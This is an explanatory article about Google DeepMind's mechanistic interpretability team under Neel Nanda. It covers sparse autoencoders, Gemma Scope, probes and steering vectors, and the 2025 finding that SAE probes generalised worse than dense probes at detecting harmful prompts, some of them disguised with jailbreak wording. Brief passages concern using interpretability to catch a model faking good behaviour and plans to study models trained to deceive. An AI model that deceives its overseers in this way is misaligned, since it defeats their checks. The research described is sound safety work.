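# Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team under Neel Nanda

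## The team and the ideas its work rests on

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is a small research group at Google's main AI laboratory, which makes the Gemini models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings. The team applies it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and tries to use what it learns to make them safer. The field originally aimed to reverse-engineer a model's computation by working back from billions of learned numbers to the procedure that turns a prompt into an answer.

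Neel Nanda leads the team, whose research is one of several areas within the larger AGI Safety and Alignment Team (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people in all areas. Rohin Shah leads the larger team, which aims to reduce existential risks from AI (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*). Google DeepMind's other interpretability groups, including one under Been Kim, do separate work.

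In December 2025 the team set out its current strategy in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The essay lists eight authors: Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. The list is a fair guide to who was doing the team's main work at the time.

Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, turned down the trading firm Jane Street, and spent a gap year on three AI safety internships that he did not much enjoy. Chris Olah, whose studies of image models had started much of the field, then hired him at the AI company Anthropic as roughly the fourth member of its interpretability team. By early 2023, when he appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he was working independently and about to join DeepMind. He expected to be an ordinary researcher there. In July 2025 he told the podcast 80,000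 Hours that the team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived and that he "kind of ended up stepping into their place". The change of lead therefore came in 2023 or very soon after.

In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised for a new subteam, Applied Interpretability, to make methods that use a model's internals a standard safety tool in the models Google deploys. Conmy runs it day to day, though its members formally report to Nanda. The plan was to start with Conmy and one hire. Under its founding rule, the subteam should work on a different problem if a method based on internals cannot beat a simple alternative, such as changing the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. Conmy had already built safeguards based on internals for production models. Much of the effort went into Google's heavily optimised serving code, and later projects can reuse that work.

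### Activations and the residual stream

One result from Nanda's independent period shows how ambitious the field was at first. He trained a small network to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p, much as a clock does with hours. By studying the network's parameters, the numbers set by training, he recovered the entire algorithm it had learned, which nobody had designed. The network turns each input into sines and cosines, combines them using trigonometric identities, and scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Adding up the scores for several frequencies w widens the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest scores.

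A language model is harder to read. Nanda said in another conversation with 80,000 Hours that researchers can look at every parameter and all the intermediate working, but do not know what the numbers mean. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at a given layer for a given token.

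Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector, and may also draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, and then adds its output to the total:

new vector = old vector + the layer's output

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available to a much later one. This makes the residual stream a natural place to look for what a model has computed so far.

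### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's hidden layers, and its activation is a single number. The obvious way to interpret such a network is one neuron at a time, but this works for only some neurons. Early work on image models found neurons that responded only to curves, for instance, but also found neurons that responded to unrelated things. The most famous of these responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

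Superposition is the standard hypothesis about why some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. It holds that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. When only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Measuring this along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative values correctly detects only the first concept. This works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. However, the first neuron's activation now changes for all three concepts, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. A network with thousands of neurons has room for many more extra concepts, because a space with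 that many dimensions contains a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

Much of the field accepted this account in 2023 and 2024, but some researchers now dispute it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that he and many others misread the evidence that had convinced them. One of his main results concerns InceptionV1, the image model that the early researchers worked on. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% are when the model is given later improvements in architecture and its size and training data stay the same. He also holds that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges,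 Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly.

Nanda publicly disagrees with Cammarata and thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). A neuron may seem readable because a short description fits its strong responses, but that description may miss the weaker ones, which also feed into the computation. Still, if Cammarata is right, the tool that occupied Nanda's team in 2024 was built to solve a problem that mostly doesn't exist.

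### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength f_i for every entry in the dictionary, with most strengths coming out at exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the entries that remain:

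x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction belonging to entry i, and b is an offset that is the same for every token. Each entry is called a latent. A latent is on for a token when its strength is above zero, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. Dictionaries have many more entries than the activation has dimensions, often ten times as many or more, because superposition implies more concepts than dimensions.

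Training rewards the SAE only for reconstructing the activation accurately and using few latents to do so, without specifying which concepts to find. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Reconstruction error is the part of the original activation that the reconstruction loses, and researchers commonly measure it as a squared distance.

A toy case shows how the two pull against each other. Let the activation have three numbers, x = (4.4, 3.7, 2), let the offset be b = (1, 0, 0), and let the dictionary hold four directions:

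- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Setting f₄ = 5 and f₃ = 2 gives (1, 0, 0) + (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (4, 4, 2). Two latents are on, and the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If only one latent may be on, the best choice is d₄, with an error of 4.25. With three on, the error is zero. An SAE with a higher L0 can therefore nearly always reconstruct better, so a fair comparison between two SAEs has to hold either L0 or the error fixed, or plot the whole curve of error against L0.

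In this example, the sets {d₁, d₂, d₃} and {d₁, d₃, d₄} both reach zero error with three latents. If the model uses d₄ to represent some concept, only the second set includes that direction, but reconstruction error and L0 can't distinguish the two sets. Good scores on both measures are evidence that an SAE compresses activations well, but they don't establish that its latents are the model's own concepts.

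In 2023 and 2024, researchers hoped that the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were, at least roughly, the real units of a model's computation, and that the dictionary of latents missed little. If so, a researcher could label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it, then use the labels to read off what a model was representing at any moment. Researchers could even find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Nanda has described the most ambitious version of this hope, in which researchers understand so much of a model that the unexplained remainder is too small to hide deception. He now regards that as out of reach. The team's research was still centred on SAEs in August 2024, when it released Gemma Scope, an open collection of them. It moved most of its effort elsewhere after SAEs did poorly on practical tasks.

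### Probes and steering vectors

The linear probe, the main alternative to the SAE, is much older and simpler. It is a classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activation for each, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant c so that the score w · x + c is high for one group and low for the other. A dense probe uses the whole activation. Running it takes one multiplication per entry and a sum, which is far less computation than running the model. That matters to a company that might apply the probe to every request its users send.

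However, training a probe requires labelled data and a decision in advance about what to look for. Training an SAE requires neither, which was a large part of its appeal. A probe can also learn an incidental feature of its training examples. If all the harmful requests in the training set are long, the probe may partly learn to detect length, and then fail on test data that differ in kind from the training data.

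Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, a steering vector changes the model's behaviour. It is a direction v that researchers add to or subtract from an activation x while the model is running, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. One common way to find v is to average the activations over prompts that have some quality and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. An SAE latent can also supply the direction. Anthropic's researchers did this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of their model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because they had turned up a single latent.

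In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical turned up in the same way. He said the arithmetic would be trivial, but it would be difficult to change code that many other Google teams share and have tuned for speed, and to persuade those teams that nothing of theirs would break. Obstacles like these can keep a method that works on an open model in a laboratory from reaching a product.

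### Mentoring through MATS

Much of the work associated with the team comes from people who were never on its staff. MATS is a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its next round runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027. MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, housing and meals, plus computing worth up to $16,000 a month for technical projects. By 2026 it had supported more than 630 researchers. It reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

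Nanda chooses his own scholars by having them do research. For the early 2026 cohort, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. The five-week online phase had about 32 places and ended with a two-week sprint in pairs. About eight people were then to continue for 12 weeks in person. Each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Supervising four papers therefore takes him about six hours of scheduled meetings a week, far less than doing the work himself would.

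By July 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years, and seven of them worked at major AI companies, according to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin. MATS's undated profile page, *Neel Nanda*, also gives about 50 alumni, so its figure probably leaves out the 2026 cohort. Others went into government, including Joseph Bloom, a former scholar of Nanda's who is Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Some joined Nanda's team, including Conmy and Engels, who had both worked under him in MATS. He persuaded Engels to leave a PhD early to join.

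The fifty former scholars outnumber the signatories of the team's strategy essay several times over, and they take its habits and choice of problems to other laboratories. Advice to outside researchers has a wider reach, since Shah and Farquhar count over 70 pieces of external work that the whole AGI Safety and Alignment Team advised in two years. They also believe that the interpretability team's change of strategy significantly influenced research elsewhere. This is the organisation's assessment of its own influence, and the job figures cannot confirm it, because people who get through so demanding a selection might well have found such posts anyway. Conmy now takes his own MATS scholars, and MATS's *Arthur Conmy* notes that he also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda has no room for.

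## Gemma Scope: open sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models

In early 2024 the usual way of training a sparse autoencoder had a built-in fault: it made the strengths of the latents too small. Ideally, training would minimise the reconstruction error plus a charge for every latent that is on, which is what L0 counts. But training works by following gradients. It nudges each parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss, and a count, which jumps from one whole number to the next, has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore charged for the total strength of the latents instead, a quantity known as L1:

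loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The coefficient λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The L1 penalty pushes many latents to zero, but it also weakens the ones that should stay active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give the simplest case in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose an SAE has one latent, the correct strength is 1, and λ = 1. The loss at strength f is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the activation even though it could reconstruct all of it. Researchers call this effect shrinkage.

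### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

The encoder of an ordinary SAE determines which latents are on and estimates how strong they are. Only the first task needs a sparsity penalty, so the team's Gated SAE separates the two. A gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, a second part of the encoder estimates the latent's strength, and the SAE multiplies the two numbers. The two parts share most of their weights, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

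A gate that outputs only 1 or 0 has no slope either. The team worked around this by applying the L1 penalty to the number that the gate compares with zero. They also added a second reconstruction task that uses those same numbers, so that the gate learns to keep the latents that help with reconstruction. With these changes, each training step takes 50% more compute.

To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. It tested both kinds on a one-layer toy model, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B, and at many places in these models the Gated SAEs performed equally well with half the L0. Fixing shrinkage explains little of this improvement. When the team took an ordinary SAE trained on the toy model, froze its directions and corrected only the strengths, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also distorted the directions the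 SAE learned, which is a more serious problem for interpretability because researchers hope those directions are the model's concepts.

Better reconstruction would be of little use if the latents were harder to interpret, so raters judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. They scored each latent 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe or 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The paper concludes only that they are at least comparable in interpretability.

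Three months later the team had a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold θ. If z is the value that the encoder computes for a latent, then

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 2.0 stays at 2.0. The older function, ReLU, removes only negative values, so it would leave the latent weakly active at 0.3, which is probably a false positive. Subtracting 0.5 from every input before applying ReLU would remove the false positive, but it would also reintroduce shrinkage by turning 2.0 into 1.5.

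A Gated SAE with shared weights in fact computes the same function. What changed was the training, which now charges for L0 directly:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × L0

For a single activation, L0 is the number of latents that are on. Suppose λ = 0.25, the latent's direction has length 1, and no other latent covers the same part of the activation. If the latent's value is 0.3, leaving it off adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the error, which is less than the 0.25 penalty for turning it on. If its value is 2.0, leaving it off adds 4, so turning it on gives a lower loss. The added error equals the penalty at 0.5, because 0.5² = 0.25, so training should find a threshold of 0.5.

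The trouble is getting there. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.51 changes nothing for an input of 0.3 or 2.0. The loss for any one activation stays flat until θ passes the input, and then it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The average loss over very many activations does change smoothly, though, because a few inputs always lie close to the threshold. Its slope with respect to θ is

(average error added by dropping a latent at the threshold − λ) × (density of inputs at θ)

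The team estimates this slope from the inputs that fall in a narrow band around θ. The threshold rises if dropping the latents in this band would add less error than λ, and falls if it would add more. The band is 0.001 wide after the activations are scaled to a standard size. A much narrower band would include too few inputs and make the estimates noisy, while a much wider one would bias them. All other parameters get their gradients only from the reconstruction error, so active latents aren't penalized for how strongly they activate.

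On Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs with the same L0. They also matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest latents for each token. JumpReLU SAEs take less compute to train than either, because they don't need the second reconstruction task used for Gated SAEs or the sorting used for TopK. Five raters looked at 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three designs about equally interpretable.

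The team also had a language model, Gemini Flash, write a description of each latent and then use it to predict where the latent would be on. The three designs again scored similarly. An SAE with random, untrained weights did much worse but still scored clearly above zero, so a description that predicts a latent somewhat better than chance is weak evidence that the latent means anything. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU "a mild improvement", which seems right. More of its latents than a Gated SAE's were on for over 10% of all tokens, a drawback that mattered later.

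### The 2024 release

The team used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind announced on 31 July 2024; the paper (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) followed in August. Earlier work on larger models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer. The team wanted to let researchers follow a computation through the whole model, which requires SAEs throughout it.

Each transformer layer has two sub-layers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Gemma Scope has SAEs for a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after both. The table gives the coverage, with layers numbered from 0.

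| Gemma 2 model | Where | Dictionary widths (latents per SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | All three places, every layer | 16K, 65K |
| 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K |
| 2B | Residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 1M |
| 9B (42 layers) | All three places, every layer | 16K, 131K |
| 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K |
| 9B | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 1M |
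| 9B, chat version | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16K, 131K |
| 27B (46 layers) | Residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 131K |

Most of the more than 400 SAEs come from full coverage of the two smaller models, with 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 for the 2B model and 42 × 3 × 2 = 252 for the 9B. The team also trained versions of each SAE with different L0, which brings the total to more than 2,000. The 400 have over 30 million latents in total, though many of these probably overlap. The team trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

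Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that there was no agreed way to measure how good an SAE is. The team's main test in 2024 was to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model was running and measure how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The team later came to see reconstruction and sparsity scores as poor measures of progress.

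Replacing the residual stream did more damage than replacing the output of a sub-layer, as expected, since a single sub-layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Of the kinds of text tested, the SAEs performed best on formulaic mathematics problems. They performed worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because their training text was mostly English.

The team trained nearly all its SAEs on base models, which have only learned to continue text, but the public mostly uses versions trained further as assistants. On 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the base model's SAEs damaged the model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version itself, though their reconstruction error was worse. The team guesses that chat training mostly reweights existing concepts and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

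Wider SAEs gave better reconstructions, but some of their extra capacity goes to finer distinctions rather than new concepts. A latent in a narrow SAE often splits into several more specialised ones in a wider SAE. Gemma Scope includes SAEs of several widths at layers 12 and 20 so that other people can study this splitting.

Google DeepMind also put a demo for people with no background in the field on Neuronpedia, an open website for exploring the insides of models. The demo introduces interpretability through Gemma 2 2B and lets visitors browse the SAEs and steer the model with latents. A typical page shows passages of text with each token shaded by how strongly a latent activates on it. One latent activates on idioms, including "hot" in "hot cakes" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

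### Why outsiders could not easily build it

Training a set of SAEs on this scale takes much more computing than training a linear probe. Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B.

Storage was just as much of an obstacle. One place in one layer of the 9B model produces about 100 tebibytes of activations over 8 billion tokens, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes, roughly a million copies of English Wikipedia. The team saved the activations instead of regenerating them for every training run because they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. SAEs are also small networks that process data very fast. Training a single one on the 9B model required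 reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built servers that fed the same data to many training runs at once.

University groups worked on a much smaller scale. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) calculate that an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.07 billion parameters if it has 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They proposed sharing an SAE among neighbouring layers, which cut the computation needed for training by up to half, and tested the idea on models of at most a billion parameters with a billion training tokens per SAE. Gemma Scope's full coverage is hard to reproduce, but outsiders can still train individual SAEs for big models. In *Gemma 4 SAEs*, for example, Chanin has since published one with 131,000 latents for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B.

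Covering every layer matters because researchers can't know in advance which one they will need. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study of what SAEs miss, used Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 5 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B. Layer 19 is not among the layers the team chose for extra widths, so a release limited to those layers would not have included it. Google DeepMind also credits the release with enabling research on hallucination, finding secret knowledge in models, and training safer models.

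### Gemma Scope 2 and transcoders

In December 2025 the team released a successor for Gemma 3, covering the base and chat versions of all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer of all ten models. The first release had covered only three layers of its 27B model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters.

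The main addition is the transcoder. An SAE can show which concepts are present at a given point in the model, but not how the model got from one to the next. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's MLP and learns to predict its output, again as a sum of a few dictionary directions, so it approximates a step of the computation.

This makes it possible to trace causes from one layer to another. An MLP is nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one part of its input depends on the rest, so the contributions of separate concepts are hard to pull apart. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, and with the attention patterns held fixed, the direct connection between two latents is linear. Leaving aside a rescaling step, an earlier latent with strength f and output direction d adds

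f × (d · e)

to the input of a later latent that reads along direction e. If the earlier latent has a strength of 2 and the overlap d · e is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. A researcher can calculate every such contribution and draw the latents behind an answer as a graph, a method that Anthropic developed.

The first Gemma Scope included one set of transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B, but they damaged the model's predictions more than MLP SAEs with the same L0. Earlier work on the small model GPT-2 had found the opposite, and the team could not say why. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mostly recommends skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. Part of what an MLP does is roughly linear, and the extra path handles that part without using latents. The release also includes cross-layer transcoders for the 270M and 1B models. These model the MLPs of all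 layers together. In the team's comparison on Gemma 3 1B, they needed fewer latents than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on an answer.

Outside researchers soon used both kinds of tool. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for the latents behind a model's handling of stored memories, first in the Qwen 3 models and then, with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, in Gemma 3. The study measured causal effects against a control that removed random latents from the same layers. In the 1B model, managing memories scored 0.27, writing them 0.06 and reading them 0.05. In the 4B model, writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. As model size increased, these abilities became detectable in the same order as in Qwen 3. Checking this required comparable transcoders for more than one model size.

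Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used the SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra, an independent researcher, trained the model further on 2,000 logical reasoning examples and compared its activations before and after. At layer 22, the two sets of activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between their SAE latents was only 0.557. When the training was on mathematics or on refusing harmful requests, the latent similarity was about 0.71.

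Chopra interprets this as a real change in what the model represents that is not visible in the raw activations. This interpretation may be too strong. A cosine similarity of 0.960 is an angle of about 16 degrees, which is not negligible, and a latent close to its threshold can switch on or off after a tiny change. Some of the drop could therefore come from the thresholds of an SAE fitted to the original model.

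By this second release, the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, still hoped the community would find them useful. McDougall and colleagues add that the quality of open research built on the first release had encouraged them, that more and more researchers were using SAEs to trace circuits, and that full sets of SAEs remained expensive to train. They were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", the kind of work that had produced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs the year before. In their list of open problems, they now ask outsiders to find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

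## The 2025 test of sparse autoencoders and the decision to deprioritise them

By early 2025 Nanda's team had put much of its effort into SAEs and still could not tell how well they worked. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so the team could not check the latents against one. The informal evidence was mixed. The latents had far more structure than chance would produce, but typing an ordinary sentence into Neuronpedia would turn up active latents that did not match any clear description.

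Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in a March 2025 post how the team tried to get round this. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help researchers find out whether a model is faking good behaviour, then SAEs should make something new possible today. So they looked for a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, with a clear measure of success, on which SAEs might outperform other methods. Even if SAEs fell slightly short of a strong simple method, that would have been a good enough sign, provided they worked differently from it.

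The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, which differ in kind from the training data. A dense probe can easily pick up spurious cues, such as prompt length, that stop working on OOD prompts. A k-sparse SAE probe can use only k of an SAE's latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small cluster of latents. If so, a probe with only a few latents would have to rely on those concepts and should generalise better than a dense probe.

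### Detecting harmful intent

The team ran the experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using activations from layer 20. They trained each probe to detect whether the user's intent was harmful, regardless of whether the model would have refused. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's refusals, to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

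The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the out-of-distribution (OOD) set 3,850. The OOD set drew on different collections, including one of prompts that look toxic but aren't, and it used disguises that never appeared in training.

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

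Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. With more latents, the SAE probes became nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt. This took about 20 latents according to the post's summary, though according to its results section, five or more largely close the gap. On the OOD prompts, the SAE probes got distinctly worse but the dense probe did not, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

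The SAEs may have performed poorly because they lacked concepts specific to conversation. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs solely on chat data worked about as well.

In another test, the team removed the limit on the number of latents by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. This lowered the probe's score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the OOD prompts, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Restricting the probe to a few latents can't explain this loss, so the SAE was probably discarding information that the dense probe needed to generalise.

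Smith and colleagues could not determine which of several explanations was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or their dictionaries may represent the spurious cues just as well as the real ones, so making a probe sparse would not favour the real cues.

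The SAEs proved useful before the main comparison began. The team found that one of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which also helped the dense probe. Without that clean-up, the dense probe would presumably have relied on those differences and generalised less well, so the final scores understate the SAEs' contribution.

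### Tests on other tasks

One task on one model is weak evidence, but a larger study appeared at about the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the options and checked whether the test score improved.

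With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this and hoped that SAEs would help in harder conditions. They tested as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and data with up to half the training labels wrong. SAE probes had no average advantage in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression (a standard linear probe) generalised better than SAE probes.

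In one of the eight, a latent with a sensible description responded to something narrower than that description suggested. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the latent did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into an earlier Anthropic result, in which SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, not just its value on the last token. Doing the same raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But a dense probe that could also use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to attend to, reduced the share to 8.7%. SAE latents also revealed some flaws in datasets, but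 simpler methods turned out to reveal them too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that using SAEs was still considerably easier in practice, since tools like Neuronpedia already existed. They also expect the simpler method to miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest cue.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) found that suppressing several biology latents at once removed hazardous knowledge, but with side effects at least as large as those of an existing technique. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at steering a model to include a given concept in its answers.

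These studies were not fully independent of the team. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored the probing study, which came out of MATS, and Conmy co-authored the unlearning study. But any bias would more likely have favoured SAEs, because these researchers had spent years building them. Kantamneni and Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

### Latents that are on too often

The March post also cast doubt on how the team had been measuring interpretability. The usual score is an average that counts every latent equally, but some latents are on for more than 10% of tokens, and these are often the hardest to interpret. Suppose an SAE has 990 latents that score 0.9 and are each on for 0.1% of tokens, plus ten that score 0.1 and are each on for half of all tokens. The ordinary average is 0.89, yet about six latents are on for a typical token, and five of them are low-scoring ones. Weighting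 each score by how often the latent is on gives 0.23, which is much closer to what a researcher would see when inspecting a prompt.

The L0 penalty does nothing to prevent this. Averaged over many tokens, L0 is the sum of the latents' frequencies p_i, so one latent that is on half the time costs as much as 500 latents that are each on for 0.1% of tokens. The team tried a penalty that grows faster for frequent latents:

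penalty = λ × Σ (p_i + p_i² / p₀)

With p₀ = 0.1, and leaving out λ, the penalty is now 3.0 for the one frequent latent and 0.505 for the 500 rare ones combined. This change removed most of the high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

The choice of weighting changed how the SAE designs compared. With equal weights there was no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. With frequency weights, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose, but those trained with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0. Gated SAEs did best at low L0. The team's 2024 ratings showed its designs to be about equally interpretable, but the team had sampled latents without regard to frequency, so that finding is weak evidence about the latents a researcher meets most often. It is also uncertain whether the new penalty helps, because it may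 only split an obscure latent into several rarer ones that are just as obscure.

### What the team decided

The team deprioritised only work on understanding and improving SAEs as a method, which it called "fundamental SAE research", and did so "for the moment". It planned to study what changes between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues found the harmful-intent result disheartening but did not think it would have justified the change without the other studies.

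The team thought that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They wrote that the field had probably over-invested in them, and that those who carried on should spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. But they did not call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them. The team would keep using SAEs, particularly to explore puzzling behaviour, and might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

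### Did the test measure the right thing?

The post set off an exchange on X, which Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, later copied into the post's comments. In the exchange, Nanda said SAEs were still promising for finding unforeseen concepts. The experiment had tested the other early hopes, that SAEs would represent each concept crisply and leave nothing out.

Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Since this idea is not specific to SAEs, he thought the negative result counted against interpretability more broadly, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help. He also would not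 count the winning probe as interpretability, because the team used it only to classify prompts and learned nothing from its direction.

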